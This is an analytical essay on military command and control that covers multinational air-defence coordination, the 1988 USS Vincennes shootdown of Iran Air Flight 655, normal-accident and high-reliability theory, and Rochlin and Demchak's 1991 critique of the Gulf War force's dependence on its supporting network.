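# Coordinating many weapon systems at once, from the 1991 Gulf War to autonomous and AI-enabled forces

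## How a force runs many weapons at the same time

Armed forces usually fight with several weapons at once. Missile batteries, warships, aircraft, radars and drones operate in the same area, and commanders have to give them targets, pass information between them and keep them from hitting each other. Command and control means the people, procedures and equipment through which commanders direct forces and learn what those forces are doing.

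The 1991 Gulf War drew attention to how a force coordinates many weapons. A coalition led by the United States drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in about six weeks, and many observers credited its new precision weapons. Two American scholars, Gene Rochlin and Chris Demchak, argued that year that the victory owed more to the network that supplied, informed and directed the weapons, and that this network was also the force's weakest point. Their argument matters again now that armies are buying weapons that can select and attack targets without further human action. Most of these weapons have narrow missions, and an air-defense battery can carry out its mission exactly as designed and still shoot down a friendly aircraft if nobody has told the crew that the aircraft is coming.

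Air defence shows most clearly how coordination works, because friendly and hostile objects share the same sky and crews have minutes or seconds to tell them apart. In a hypothetical example, three allied countries are defending a port. One has a missile battery behind the town, the second has a warship forty kilometres offshore, and the third has two fighters flying home at dusk from a strike, just as the enemy sends several dozen attack drones towards the port. The rear fighter is damaged and dropping behind its leader. Its radio still works, but the device that answers friendly identification signals has failed.

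### From detection to shot

The air headquarters coordinates flights in advance through a daily air tasking order, which lists the aircraft that will fly, their missions, their times and their identification codes. Planning each order takes about three days. A companion airspace control order sets out the corresponding routes, zones, heights and times. NATO's airspace control doctrine, *AJP-3.3.5*, requires planners to keep the two orders on matching cycles and to send out changes quickly. A battery crew that missed the latest order would check aircraft against the previous day's list. Even the current list is incomplete, because some low-flying army helicopters and small drones never appear on it.

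**Detection.** A headland hides low-flying aircraft from the battery's radar until they are about 20 kilometres away. At 250 metres per second, the damaged fighter covers that distance in 80 seconds. The warship's radar detects it 100 kilometres from the port, which gives the battery 400 seconds if the ship passes the information on. Such blind spots are common. According to the US Army's air defence manual, *FM 3-01* (2020), a Patriot battery (the main US ground-based system against aircraft and shorter-range missiles) has only one radar, which covers a sector rather than the full circle.

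A **track** is a running digital record of one object, with its position, course and assigned identity. A radar detection becomes a track when a computer or an operator judges that something is really there. The ship gives the track a number and sends it over a data link, a radio network such as Link 16 that carries tracks and orders between units. If the link fails, the battery again has only 80 seconds.

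If the link works, the battery's own radar creates a second track when it finds the fighter. Software must then compare the two tracks' position, height, speed and course to decide whether to merge them. The tracks will never match perfectly. A report that is four seconds old puts the fighter a kilometre behind its true position, and an error of half a degree in the ship's measure of its own heading shifts a target 60 kilometres away by another 500 metres. If the software merges only tracks within 500 metres of each other, one fighter may appear as two, one of them without an identity. With a limit of two kilometres, the software may merge the fighter with another aircraft passing nearby, so that a single label covers both. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that US air defences in the 2003 invasion of Iraq lacked both the communication links and the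 ability to match tracks from different sensors.

The damaged fighter has made this harder by falling back. Operators may show a formation as one track, with a field for the number of aircraft, but only while the aircraft hold steady spacing, speed and course. Once the rear fighter drops out, it appears as a new contact with no history. An operator could copy the leader's friendly label to it. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff allow for this in *JP 3-01*, their doctrine for countering air and missile threats (2017 edition), but warn that doing so can also protect a hostile aircraft trailing the formation.

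**Identification.** The battery now uses identification friend or foe (IFF). It sends the contact a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft's transponder automatically returns a coded reply. Both ends need compatible equipment and the current cryptographic key. NATO now requires Mode 5 IFF and treats its predecessor, Mode 4, as obsolete. A correct reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence, because the transponder may be broken, as it is here, loaded with the wrong key, or switched off. The airspace control order can include a line beyond which crews switch IFF off on the way to a target and another where they switch it back on, and a tired pilot can forget to switch it back on.

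If an aircraft's transponder does not reply, the crew needs another way to identify it. Under *JP 3-01*, positive identification can come from a pilot's authenticated radio report of position that a controller matches to the radar contact, from visual recognition, or from sensors that detect the characteristic signature of an aircraft type. If none of these is available, crews can use procedural identification, which relies on the aircraft's behaviour. Planners reserve corridors through the defences for returning aircraft, with set heights, directions and times, and crews presume that an aircraft following these rules is friendly. An aircraft that breaks them may be presumed hostile if nothing else identifies it. This protects a pilot whose transponder has failed, but only if both the pilot and the battery have received the corridor's details and the aircraft is not too damaged to follow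 it. An enemy who learns the route can also use it, so fighters sometimes patrol near the entrance to check that nobody has followed the returning aircraft in.

Drones are hard to fit into these arrangements. Many small friendly drones carry no IFF and look the same as hostile ones, so a force has little besides separate heights and areas to tell them apart.

Doctrine lets the commander decide how sure a crew must be of a target's identity before firing. In a mass attack, a commander may accept less certain identification, and so a greater risk of hitting friendly forces, to keep a missile from getting through.

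**Threat evaluation.** The crew next ranks its tracks by the danger each poses to the places it is defending. To do this, it needs the theatre commander's prioritised list of defended assets and the expected times of returning flights. The returning fighter is fast and low, and it is heading for the port because its airfield lies just beyond. On radar alone, it resembles an attacker. Without the flight times, the crew may rank it above all the slow drones.

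**Engagement authority.** Someone must have the authority to order or permit a shot. *JP 3-01* separates this from the authority to assign an identity and the authority to prepare an attack, for instance by pointing a weapon. In its example, a sector commander or someone higher decides whether to fire at aircraft, but missile crews decide for themselves whether to fire at ballistic missiles, because there is no time to ask. Who decides therefore depends on how the track is identified. If a computer misidentified the fighter as a ballistic missile, the crew could fire without asking anyone.

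The general rule in force at that moment matters as much. Under "weapons tight", the normal status, crews may fire only at targets identified as hostile. Under "weapons free", they may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly. A battery may therefore fire at an unidentified fighter only under "weapons free". US forces generally pass the status by voice and text chat rather than over the data link, so a crew can have an excellent picture of the sky while following an outdated rule. A crew that loses all contact with its headquarters becomes responsible for its own shots, under the last rules it received.

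A ship and a missile battery each need to know what the other is firing at, or both may fire at the same drone while another gets past. How much the crew does depends on the weapon. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked with Patriot for decades, describes that system's two modes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it.

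In the scene, the pilot reaches a controller by radio, the controller matches the voice report to the contact, and a label marking the contact as friendly arrives over the data link with seconds to spare. The commander still has to choose between "cease fire" and "hold fire." "Cease fire" stops further launches at a target but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire," the emergency order, also requires the crew to stop those missiles if the equipment allows.

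### Why the problem grows faster than the force

The port had three allied participants, or four counting the fighters separately. As a force grows, the number of pairs of systems that can interfere with each other grows much faster than the number of systems. Each of *n* systems can interfere with *n* − 1 others, so counting each pair once gives *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. Ten systems have 45 pairs and sixty have 1,770, about 39 times as many for six times the systems. Adding a sixty-first system creates sixty more pairs.

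The formula gives the maximum number of pairwise relations, but it doesn't measure workload, because many pairs never come near each other and some conflicts involve three or more systems. Encounters can still add up quickly. The Defense Science Board counted about 60 Patriot fire units and 41,000 coalition flights in the 2003 campaign. If every unit could have observed every flight, there would have been 2.46 million encounters, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three mistakes. The real number of encounters must have been lower, since no battery covers a whole country, but the panel drew the same lesson, that very rare failures become likely when there are enough chances for them.

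Commanders respond by organising the force so that most pairs of units never need to coordinate directly. They can separate units by airspace or by schedule. For example, a missile engagement zone normally belongs to ground-based or ship-based missiles and a fighter engagement zone to fighters, so the two do not have to coordinate every shot. A hierarchy also helps. If sixty units report to six sector commanders, who report to one air defence commander, the force needs 66 lines of command instead of 1,770 separate arrangements between pairs of units.

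Boundaries between sectors are weak points because an attacker can cross from one to the next in the middle of an engagement. Fixed zones can also leave the best-placed weapon idle. Commanders can put missiles and fighters into one joint engagement zone, but *JP 3-01* reserves this for cases where they have high confidence in the shared air picture and in their control of the fighters. The joint zone uses the weapons more fully but leaves less spare time or capacity to catch a mistake.

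Airspace control involves a similar choice. Under positive control, controllers track and direct aircraft by radar, IFF and radio, which uses airspace more efficiently. Procedural control relies on corridors and timetables agreed in advance, so it holds up better under jamming and cyberattack. NATO tells planners to keep procedural measures ready as a backup, which seems sensible, though they help only if crews have practised switching to them.

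### Deconfliction, interoperability and integration

The port scene shows the difference between deconfliction, interoperability and integration. Deconfliction means that forces keep out of each other's way by dividing up space, time, targets or radio frequencies. The fighters stay in their corridor, the battery does not fire into it, and they need to exchange nothing else. The ship and the battery are interoperable if the ship's radar track appears on the battery's screen and the crew can use it. Integration joins separate systems so that they share data, tasks and authority and act as one force. An integrated defence might launch the battery's missile using the ship's radar track, with one commander choosing which weapon fires.

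Weapon systems must be interoperable to be integrated, but interoperability does not guarantee integration. According to *FM 3-01*, the US Army's different air defence systems were still "coordinated but not integrated" when combined as of 2020. Commanders picked one system to engage a threat, and the crews of the others watched to see whether they needed to follow up.

### What a coalition adds

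The ship, the battery and the fighters belong to three countries, and each country keeps some control over its own forces. NATO has several standard arrangements for warships. In the usual one, a naval commander keeps tactical control, and the ship coordinates with the air operations centre before firing its longer-range missiles at a target that is not an immediate threat to it or the units it supports. In another, the air commander takes tactical control and may delegate it to the air defence commander ashore. The naval commander keeps wider operational control and remains responsible for supplies.

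Rules of engagement, the orders that set when forces may shoot, can also differ between allies. Some governments attach national caveats that bar their forces from certain operations. Officers in the field may lack the authority to agree to common rules for their country, and getting an answer from each government takes time. If a coalition's rules appear to conflict with the American right of self-defence, US forces follow US rules until their chain of command resolves the conflict. The crews of the battery and the ship could therefore agree on what a track is and still have different permissions to fire.

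IFF and secure data links depend on cryptographic keys, and a country may be unwilling to release its keys, its sensor data or the details of a secret mission to every partner. An ally without the keys cannot answer a coded IFF query. Data-link standards and displays also differ, so operators may not all receive the same identity information about a track. *JP 3-01* suggests using fewer identity labels to limit the confusion.

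Language differences also add risk. "Cease fire" and "hold fire" sound similar to an outsider, and under stress a crew working in a second language may not remember which one stops a missile already in the air. Standard code words, joint rehearsals and common doctrine help, but allies do not accept all of the doctrine. *AJP-3.3*, NATO's doctrine for air operations, records a reservation that entry requirements based on an aircraft's generation could exclude qualified aircraft.

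### Automated, autonomous and AI-enabled systems

Machines already run much of the port's defence. An IFF transponder is automated, meaning that it follows fixed rules. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets without further human action. An AI-enabled system uses a machine-learned model for some function, such as recognising drones in camera images, and may or may not be autonomous. For example, a weapon that uses a learned model to detect drones is AI-enabled, but it is not autonomous if a person has to approve every shot.

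Patriot in automatic mode can complete an engagement with no further human action, but an engineer for the contractor told Hawley that its control logic came from Safeguard, an American anti-missile system of the early 1970s. Hawley reserves "autonomy" for systems in which people cannot intervene at all, and calls a system "near-autonomous" when operators watch it loosely and can still overrule it. In US air defence doctrine, a battery conducts "autonomous operations" when it has lost contact with headquarters, even if its crew makes every decision by hand.

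## The Vincennes shootdown and theories of complex organisations, 1984 to 1990

During the 1980s, American social scientists disagreed about whether any organisation could run dangerous, closely connected machinery for years without a disaster. Gene Rochlin joined the debate at the University of California, Berkeley, where Chris Demchak wrote a doctoral thesis on the US Army's new tank. They drew on the debate in their 1991 paper on the Gulf War. By then they could also consider the case of the cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988 while the ship's computers were correctly recording the airliner's height, course and civilian code.

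### Normal accidents and high reliability

Charles Perrow, a sociologist at Yale, set out the pessimistic case in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Perrow asked how the parts of a technology affect one another. The parts of an assembly line do so in an expected order, and a worker can usually see where a fault began. The parts of a nuclear plant can interact in ways that no designer planned and no operator can see at the time, which Perrow called complex interactions.

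Perrow also considered how quickly trouble spreads. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance in one part quickly affects others. Its steps must follow a fixed order, the process cannot be delayed, and there is little slack, meaning spare people, parts, time or duplicate functions that could absorb the disturbance. A university has complex interactions but loose coupling, since a problem in one department can usually be dealt with later. A dam is tightly coupled but has simple interactions. Nuclear plants have both complex interactions and tight coupling.

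At Three Mile Island a relief valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Misled by another gauge, they cut back the emergency cooling water. Each fault was small, and nobody had foreseen the combination. Perrow called this a system accident. He also called it "normal", meaning that it follows from how the system is built, not that it happens often.

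Perrow thought that extra safety devices would not solve the problem, because each one adds parts that can interact with the rest. Reorganising the staff would not solve it either, in his view, because no organisation could meet two conflicting requirements at once. Complex interactions require people on the spot who are free to investigate and improvise, while tight coupling leaves no time to investigate and so requires central control and drilled responses.

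*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987), by Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, describes fieldwork on US Navy aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and bombs. Many of the sailors leave each year, yet serious accidents were rare given how many opportunities there were for them. The paper attributes this to habits that an organisation chart would not show. Rank governs routine work, but during flight operations authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem. Even the most junior sailor on deck has a duty to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, without asking first. Several people follow each landing over shared voice circuits and check one another. Constant turnover keeps everyone training, which stops procedures from going stale. Much of this duplicated effort is what Perrow calls slack.

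The carriers' record counts against Perrow only if carriers are complex and tightly coupled, and only if they have run enough operations that a system accident should have happened by now. Both points are open to dispute. For instance, a landing officer can wave off a bad approach and send the pilot round again, which loosens the coupling. The case for high reliability would be weaker if an organisation with all the habits the reliability researchers favour still suffered a disaster from the interaction of its parts, and weaker still if one of its safeguards had triggered the disaster. In practice, each side can explain away contrary evidence. After a disaster, a defender of high reliability can decide that the organisation was never very reliable, and after a decade without one, a follower of Perrow can attribute the record to luck. The political scientist Scott Sagan tried to overcome this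 problem by studying near misses with American nuclear weapons. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he judged that they fitted Perrow's theory better.

Demchak studied an army workshop, where trouble spreads more slowly. The M1 Abrams tank, new in the early 1980s, had a turbine engine, a thermal sight and a computer that aimed the gun. Demchak, whose full study appeared as *Military Organizations, Complex Machines* (1991), argued that such a machine makes the army around it more complex. The army wanted soldiers with modest training to keep the tank running, so much of the repair work was plugging in a test set and swapping the module it identified as faulty. Knowledge of how the tank worked moved from the unit to specialists and depots. If the test set picked the wrong module, the mechanic sent a good part away and the tank stayed broken. The unit then needed more spares, more specialists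 and faster transport, each of which could fail in turn, so even a weapon that fights alone may depend on a long chain of other people's work. Extra parts and broadly trained mechanics give a commander slack to absorb such surprises, but they cost money, and the tank was supposed to save labour.

### Seven minutes over the Strait of Hormuz

In the summer of 1988 Iran and Iraq were attacking each other's shipping, and American warships were escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf. A year earlier an Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark, whose crew had not treated the aircraft as a threat. The United States then revised its rules to stress that captains did not have to wait to be shot at. The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that joins radar, computers and missiles. The Navy had designed it to defend aircraft carriers on the open ocean. In *Formal Investigation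 into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988) reconstructed the events of 3 July from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony. The times below are in Iranian local time.

The shootdown followed a surface fight with Iranian gunboats. At about 07:00 the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw gunboats approaching a merchant ship, and at 07:42 the area commander sent the cruiser Vincennes north to investigate. At 09:45 the crew of the cruiser's helicopter reported that a group of boats had fired on them. According to a 1993 U.S. Naval Institute case study, the pilot later testified that he had flown within two to three miles of the boats, although his orders were to stay four miles away. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser north at high speed and placed the Elmer Montgomery under his control. He asked for permission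 to fire on the boats at 10:09 and received it at 10:11, and both ships opened fire at 10:13.

They were still firing at 10:17, when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian fighters also used. The table compares the data on the tapes with what happened in the ship's combat information centre, the darkened room from which officers direct the fighting. Distances are in nautical miles (one nautical mile is 1.85 kilometres).

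| Time | Aegis data on the airliner | In the combat information centre |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 miles away, civilian code 6760 | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:18 | 44 miles, 2,500 feet | The identification supervisor checks the airline timetable and misses the flight |
| 10:19 | 40 miles, 4,000 feet | First radio warning, on the military distress frequency |
| 10:20 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet | The supervisor reports the code of an Iranian F-14 fighter; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
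| 10:21 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Headquarters agrees that the ship may fire at 20 miles, after a warning; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
| 10:22 | 20 miles, 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire; several operators later recall a descent from about this point |
| 10:23 | 16 miles, 11,230 feet | The tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, begins calling out ranges at every gap on the voice circuit, then falling heights |
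| 10:24 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet at launch | Rogers turns the firing key |

Two missiles hit the airliner eight miles from the ship, at 13,500 feet and still climbing. All 290 people on board died.

The first error, the fighter's code, came from a setting on the IFF equipment. The supervisor used a separate unit that accepted replies only from a distance he set by hand. He set it for the airliner over Bandar Abbas and left it there for almost 90 seconds, so the unit kept accepting replies from the airfield after the airliner had flown on. Layers of air over the warm sea were bending radio signals along the surface that morning and carrying them unusually far, so a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas could have answered. Fogarty thought such an aircraft had probably sent the reply. The code matched one that Iranian F-14s had used, and the supervisor announced a possible F-14. The main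 Aegis computers never attached that code to the airliner.

An operator then typed "F-14" beside the track on the large screens in front of Rogers, where the label appeared without the evidence for it. Those screens could not show height, which appeared only as a number on the smaller readout at each console. Rogers was watching the gunboats and relied on the officer beside him for information about aircraft. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to keep the second gun pointing at the boats, and books and loose equipment fell across the room.

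For the Gulf, Rogers had also moved his most trusted air-defence officer to the seat next to him and put a less experienced officer, not fully qualified for the post, at the console from which the ship's air defence was normally run. The trusted officer also had to handle radio reports to headquarters. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, endorsed most of Fogarty's findings and added that the rearrangement had in effect removed a double check. The readout directly in front of the trusted officer would have shown the aircraft climbing, but he told Rogers it was descending because the men at the consoles had told him so.

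The airliner's pilot had little chance to correct the Vincennes crew's mistake. He was probably talking to air traffic control during the climb and not monitoring the distress frequency. Some of the warnings were addressed to an "Iranian F-14". The Naval Institute, drawing on the Navy's report to the international aviation authorities, found that only one warning was unmistakably meant for the airliner. The frigate USS Sides sent it 40 seconds before the missile launch.

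The crew's mistaken belief persisted after the shootdown. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first told the public that the aircraft had been diving and was outside its normal corridor, and he overstated its speed. In *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, the Los Angeles Times later compared his statements with Fogarty's findings, which contradicted all three.

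### Track number 4474

Some of the crew may have reported a descent because they were reading the altitude of a different aircraft. Dotterway (1992) developed this explanation from interviews with Rogers in a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*. The Vincennes had first given the airliner track number 4474. The Sides, 18 miles away, reported the same aircraft over the data link as 4131. The cruiser's software correctly matched the two tracks as one aircraft and kept 4131. Nothing alerted the operators to the change, and 4474 became free for reuse.

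By Rogers's account, the destroyer USS Spruance, outside the Gulf, then assigned the number 4474 to an American A-6 attack aircraft that was descending towards its patrol area. The track reached the Vincennes through a British ship, HMS Manchester, which was just joining the link. At about 10:22 Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. Somebody typed in the number instead of selecting the airliner's symbol on the screen, and reported an aircraft descending at about 450 knots. *The Fog of War*, a later history by the Navy's own Naval History and Heritage Command, includes the same exchange and accepts that the report was accurate for 4474.

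The tapes support part of this. At 10:22 one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. The aircraft with that number was then 110 miles to the south-east, at 11,900 feet and 448 knots, so it cannot have been the airliner. Fogarty correctly found that no second aircraft had carried the number 4131, and concluded from this that no mix-up of tracks had occurred on the link. But the number that had been reassigned was 4474.

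Dotterway went further and argued that eight crew members had seen the A-6's data. She plotted the heights they remembered against time, after removing those that seemed out of sequence and those that agreed with the airliner's real climb. The remaining heights fell over time, with a correlation of −0.84 (−1 would be a perfect straight line). Adding the one recorded reading of the A-6 strengthened the correlation to −0.90. This is weak evidence, because once the memories of a climb are removed, most of those left will describe a descent, whether or not the crew saw the A-6's data.

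The timing also limits what the A-6 can explain. The crew had called the airliner an F-14 at 10:20, before anyone asked about 4474. The U.S. Naval Institute pointed out that Rogers had announced his intention to shoot before the old number reappeared, although he then held his fire for more than a minute. Track 4474 dropped out of the ship's system forty seconds after the operator looked at it, no later than about 10:23:45. Crowe placed the first false altitude report to reach Rogers just after that. If he was right, the A-6 was already gone from the system when the coordinator was calling out a descent. The reused number may well have given the crew the idea that the aircraft was diving, but it does not explain why men went on reporting a dive while their own consoles showed a climb.

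### Stress, control and command

Fogarty, advised by a Navy medical team, gave a psychological explanation for those later reports. He concluded that the coordinator, once convinced he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit, which the report called "scenario fulfillment". He also suggested a simpler error, that the coordinator had called out ranges, which were falling, and others mistook them for altitudes. He judged that Aegis had performed excellently and that Rogers might not have fired had he relied on its data alone. He recommended no disciplinary action. Crist sent the air-defence officer a private letter of censure, but Frank Carlucci, the Secretary of Defense, had it withdrawn on Crowe's advice. Carlucci promised changes to the Aegis displays and psychological testing for operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

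The medical evidence was more mixed than the official conclusion. *Reconstructing Combat Decisions* (Roberts, 1992) compares the rival accounts and reproduces a passage that Rogers attributed to the same medical team. According to that passage, the team considered it "highly implausible" that five or more experienced people at separate displays would share one misperception. Five psychologists who testified to Congress for the American Psychological Association disagreed. Working from the written reports, they argued that intense stress and complex technology had produced predictable failures of judgement.

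The disagreement depends on whether the five reached their belief separately. If they did, stress is a poor explanation and the A-6 explanation becomes more attractive. Crowe doubted that the others had formed their view independently of the coordinator, and the layout of the room somewhat supports him. Many of them were on the same overloaded voice circuit, on which one man was repeating his reports more and more loudly, so they could have picked up the belief there rather than from their own consoles.

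Rochlin (1990), in *Iran Air Flight 655 and the USS Vincennes*, accepted that the crew was under stress but denied that this explained the shootdown. Warships exist to fight, so a ship that works only when its crew is calm has failed as a weapon, however well its radar performs. The Navy had cleared the crew and then the machine, which left only the misfortunes of war to blame. Rochlin thought the combination of crew and machine needed examining.

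Rochlin based his analysis on the political scientist Martin Landau's distinction between control and management. Control means fitting incoming information to a model meant to cover every case, then correcting events until they match the plan. It works if the model is complete and the information is right. Management means acting on a rough model, expecting it to be wrong and changing it along the way, as an outfielder does when chasing a fly ball. On aircraft carriers, Rochlin had watched tactical officers manage in this sense, building their own picture of a battle from many sources. He argued that on the Vincennes the missile system was instead at the centre, the tactical officer had become one of its inputs, and the captain's main job was to decide whether to let it fire.

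Rochlin also expected such equipment to change the kind of mistake people make. The crew of the Stark had overlooked a real threat, while the crew of the Vincennes accepted a false one. Reliable machines give operators few chances to practise recognising a wrong reading, and complicated ones make it hard to tell that anything is wrong. Tighter coupling between units and levels of command makes a misunderstanding harder to contain. On the Vincennes, one stray reply became a label on the captain's screen and a report to headquarters within about a minute, and headquarters had no live data link to check it.

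For evidence, Rochlin compared the cruiser with the Sides, an older and simpler ship that followed the same aircraft and, he wrote, accepted it as a civil airliner. The comparison is weaker than he suggested. Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, told the U.S. Naval Institute that he was still thinking of the aircraft as an F-14 when Rogers fired. He had judged it harmless because it was climbing, was giving off no radar signals and would not pass close to his ship, and because F-14s had no record of attacking ships. Two of his crew had recognised a pilgrim flight and recalled reporting it to his tactical officer, who did not remember hearing them. So a correct identification failed to get through on the simpler ship, much as it did on the cruiser. The Sides also had no gunboats to fight, and the airliner was not flying towards it. Carlson was astonished to hear Rogers announce that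 he would shoot, but he kept quiet because he assumed that an Aegis cruiser must have information he lacked.

That silence supports Rochlin's wider worry better than his own comparison does, because the reputation of the more advanced ship had weakened an independent check. Warnings also carried less force than they do on the carriers, where a deckhand can stop a landing outright. When an officer warned Rogers of a possible commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement and the engagement continued.

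Neither the Navy nor Rochlin gave much weight to the captain's earlier choices, but Carlson and the Naval Institute did. The Institute's case study placed the Vincennes inside Iranian territorial waters by about 10:10. Citing testimony that Crowe gave in 1992, it dated the gunboats' turn towards the cruiser to 10:12, a minute after Rogers had permission to fire. Rogers continued to deny having entered Iranian waters. The Institute argued that a slower approach would have left time to sort out both the boats and the aircraft. The captain's choices bear on Perrow's theory as well as on blame, because Perrow treated tight coupling mainly as a property of the technology. The crew had only seven minutes partly because the cruiser had spent the previous half hour running at speed towards small boats, close to a working airport.

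## Rochlin and Demchak on the Gulf War, 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The coalition began bombing on 17 January 1991, and its ground attack in late February took about 100 hours. Many American officials and commentators concluded that advanced weapons had won the war and that the country should buy more of them. Less than eight weeks after the ceasefire, Rochlin and Demchak (1991) disagreed in *Lessons of the Gulf War: Ascendant Technology and Declining Capability*, which contains more warning than praise. In their view, the satellites, radios, headquarters, repair shops and supply lines behind the weapons had mattered more than any weapon, but an enemy who broke this network could disable weapons without attacking the weapons themselves.

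### The argument

Rochlin and Demchak began with specialisation. Napoleon's army consisted of many similar batteries and battalions, which could keep fighting after heavy losses and knew they might have to act alone if messages failed to arrive. A modern force has many kinds of weapon, each with narrow missions that "must be monitored, evaluated, and integrated". For example, a jamming aircraft drops no bombs, but the bomber it protects may not survive without it, so a headquarters has to bring the two to the same place at the same time.

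Expensive weapons make control more centralised still. An army with thousands of cheap guns can share them out among its units and let some stand idle. An air force with a few dozen very expensive aircraft cannot do this, so its commanders extend the command network down to individual aircraft and pilots.

In peacetime, managers then save money by cutting duplicate jobs, giving each task to one specialised unit and linking the units electronically. This can work for a business, which rarely loses much of its staff at once and has no enemy attacking its communications. An army at war needs the spare mechanics and second radios that looked wasteful in peacetime. Without them it becomes "brittle", meaning that it is strong only until an enemy breaks its critical links.

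Politics had the same effect. After Vietnam, senior officers believed that the public would support a war only while American losses stayed low. That was a reason to choose weapons that strike from far away, which rely on somebody else to find their targets. The administration's budget for 1992 also favoured new weapons, putting spending on the next generation $6.1 billion above the Congressional Budget Office's baseline and spending on current weapons $5.6 billion below it. The same budget cut about 320,000 people from the active forces by 1995.

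Rochlin and Demchak did not object to technology as such. They noted that a personal computer can make its owner more independent as easily as it can tie the owner to a central office. They also thought American officers were less tightly controlled than Iraqi ones, who had little freedom to move without orders. American commanders could choose how to fight, but they had to request resources and support from a few central sources. The US Army said it had adopted *Auftragstaktik*, the German practice of giving a commander an aim and letting the commander choose the method. That freedom means less when the commander's supplies and air support depend on links that somebody else controls.

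Rochlin and Demchak's doubts about the price of guided weapons are less convincing. A guided bomb for the F-117 stealth aircraft cost $30,000 to $40,000, and an unguided one cost $2,000. If one unguided bomb in ten hits its target, a hit takes ten bombs on average and costs $20,000, less than one guided bomb. But dropping ten bombs can take several flights over a defended target, and each flight needs fuel, escorts and a place in the schedule. Accurate bombs may therefore reduce the load on the network in some ways while adding to it in others.

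### The six-month build-up

The paper's best evidence concerns the coalition's work before the fighting started. American helicopter pilots trained to fly very low at night, but their night-vision goggles distorted their view of the flat desert, and some pilots crashed. Helicopters stayed high and flew by day until the Army had worked out new procedures and pilots had practised them.

The Tomahawk cruise missile needed a different kind of preparation, because it steers by comparing the ground below with a stored map. When General Norman Schwarzkopf, the theatre commander, asked how many Iraqi targets the battleship USS Wisconsin could hit with its Tomahawks, the Navy answered none, because nobody had made the maps. Rochlin and Demchak wrote that effective use of the missile required the whole six months before the war. But according to the Newsweek report they cited, the maps arrived at the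 end of August, about four weeks after the invasion, so they may have overstated this example.

Demchak knew the M1 tank well and had reason to distrust the reports that 90 per cent of M1s stayed in working order during the fighting. Three years earlier, the Army had admitted that it was struggling to diagnose faults in its M1s in Europe and train enough mechanics. The tanks had done well in a large exercise there in 1982, but Demchak later found that a transport plane had been shuttling parts from the manufacturer and that the contractor had placed a repair team with each battalion.

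In the Gulf, the Army gave its units similar help on a much larger scale. It stripped units in Germany and the United States of parts, test equipment and specialists, in effect using the half of the Army that stayed behind as a depot. VII Corps, one of its main formations, nearly doubled in size. The coalition gathered 60 days of supplies, whereas American planners in Europe during the Second World War had considered five days' rations excellent. It also moved almost all of the reserve repair capacity to huge bases in Saudi Arabia, which an Iraqi attack could have crippled.

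The U.S. Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993) supports this account on communications. In late September 1990, only 65 per cent of users got through to the military telephone network on their first attempt. American officers needed three months just to get Saudi permission for a chain of microwave towers. On 24 December, Air Force headquarters was still ordering more of the computers that distributed the air tasking order, the daily list of flights. If Iraq had attacked in August, the network would have been half-built, though very few troops would have been in place either.

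*Operational Logistics and the Gulf War* (Pagonis and Krause, 1992) also stressed how much the campaign owed to supply. That emphasis is natural, since Pagonis was the general who had run the campaign's logistics. Even after six months of preparation, the military still had gaps. The Pentagon told Congress in July 1991 that it had lacked heavy transporters and that helicopters had needed extra care in the desert, according to Defense Media Network's *Gulf War Some Lessons Learned From the Land War*.

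The build-up shows that the network needed time, but not that the network won the war. Rochlin and Demchak themselves thought the United States would probably have won with fewer and less advanced weapons. To show that the network mattered more than the weapons, they would have needed a comparison, such as a force with the same aircraft and poorer communications. Biddle (1996), in *Victory Misunderstood*, offered a rival explanation, in which advanced weapons let the coalition exploit the Iraqis' lack of skill. The build-up better supports the narrower claim that the 1991 force had borrowed so much spare capacity from elsewhere that its success is weak evidence of how a leaner force would do.

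### Scuds, near misses and friendly fire

Iraq did little to disrupt the network, so Rochlin and Demchak looked for signs of fragility in the coalition's own mistakes. Satellites passing overhead led observers to mistake a flight of B-52 bombers for a barrage of Scuds, Iraq's ballistic missiles. When tanks fought at close quarters, commanders sometimes went without air support because pilots might have hit both sides. A single raid by a dozen F-16s depended on as many as eight electronic-warfare aircraft to jam or attack radars.

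Crews of AWACS aircraft, which carry a large radar and direct other planes, had to stop allied fighters from attacking returning allied bombers. This example supports the paper's argument less clearly than the others do. The fighters' mistake fits the paper's account of a crowded force whose parts endanger one another, but the AWACS crews who caught the mistake, and may have saved the bombers, were also part of the network.

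The paper also reported that the coalition diverted 15 per cent of its missions to the search for Scud launchers. The U.S. Air Force survey gives a much lower figure. Planners scheduled 4,753 anti-Scud sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) over 43 days, or about 6 per cent of average daily strike sorties. Only 553 were late changes or additions. The generals who ran the campaign did say they gave the Scuds more thought than other missions. The lower figure seems to weaken the claim that Iraq seriously disrupted the air campaign, although its 88 missiles still drew thousands of flights.

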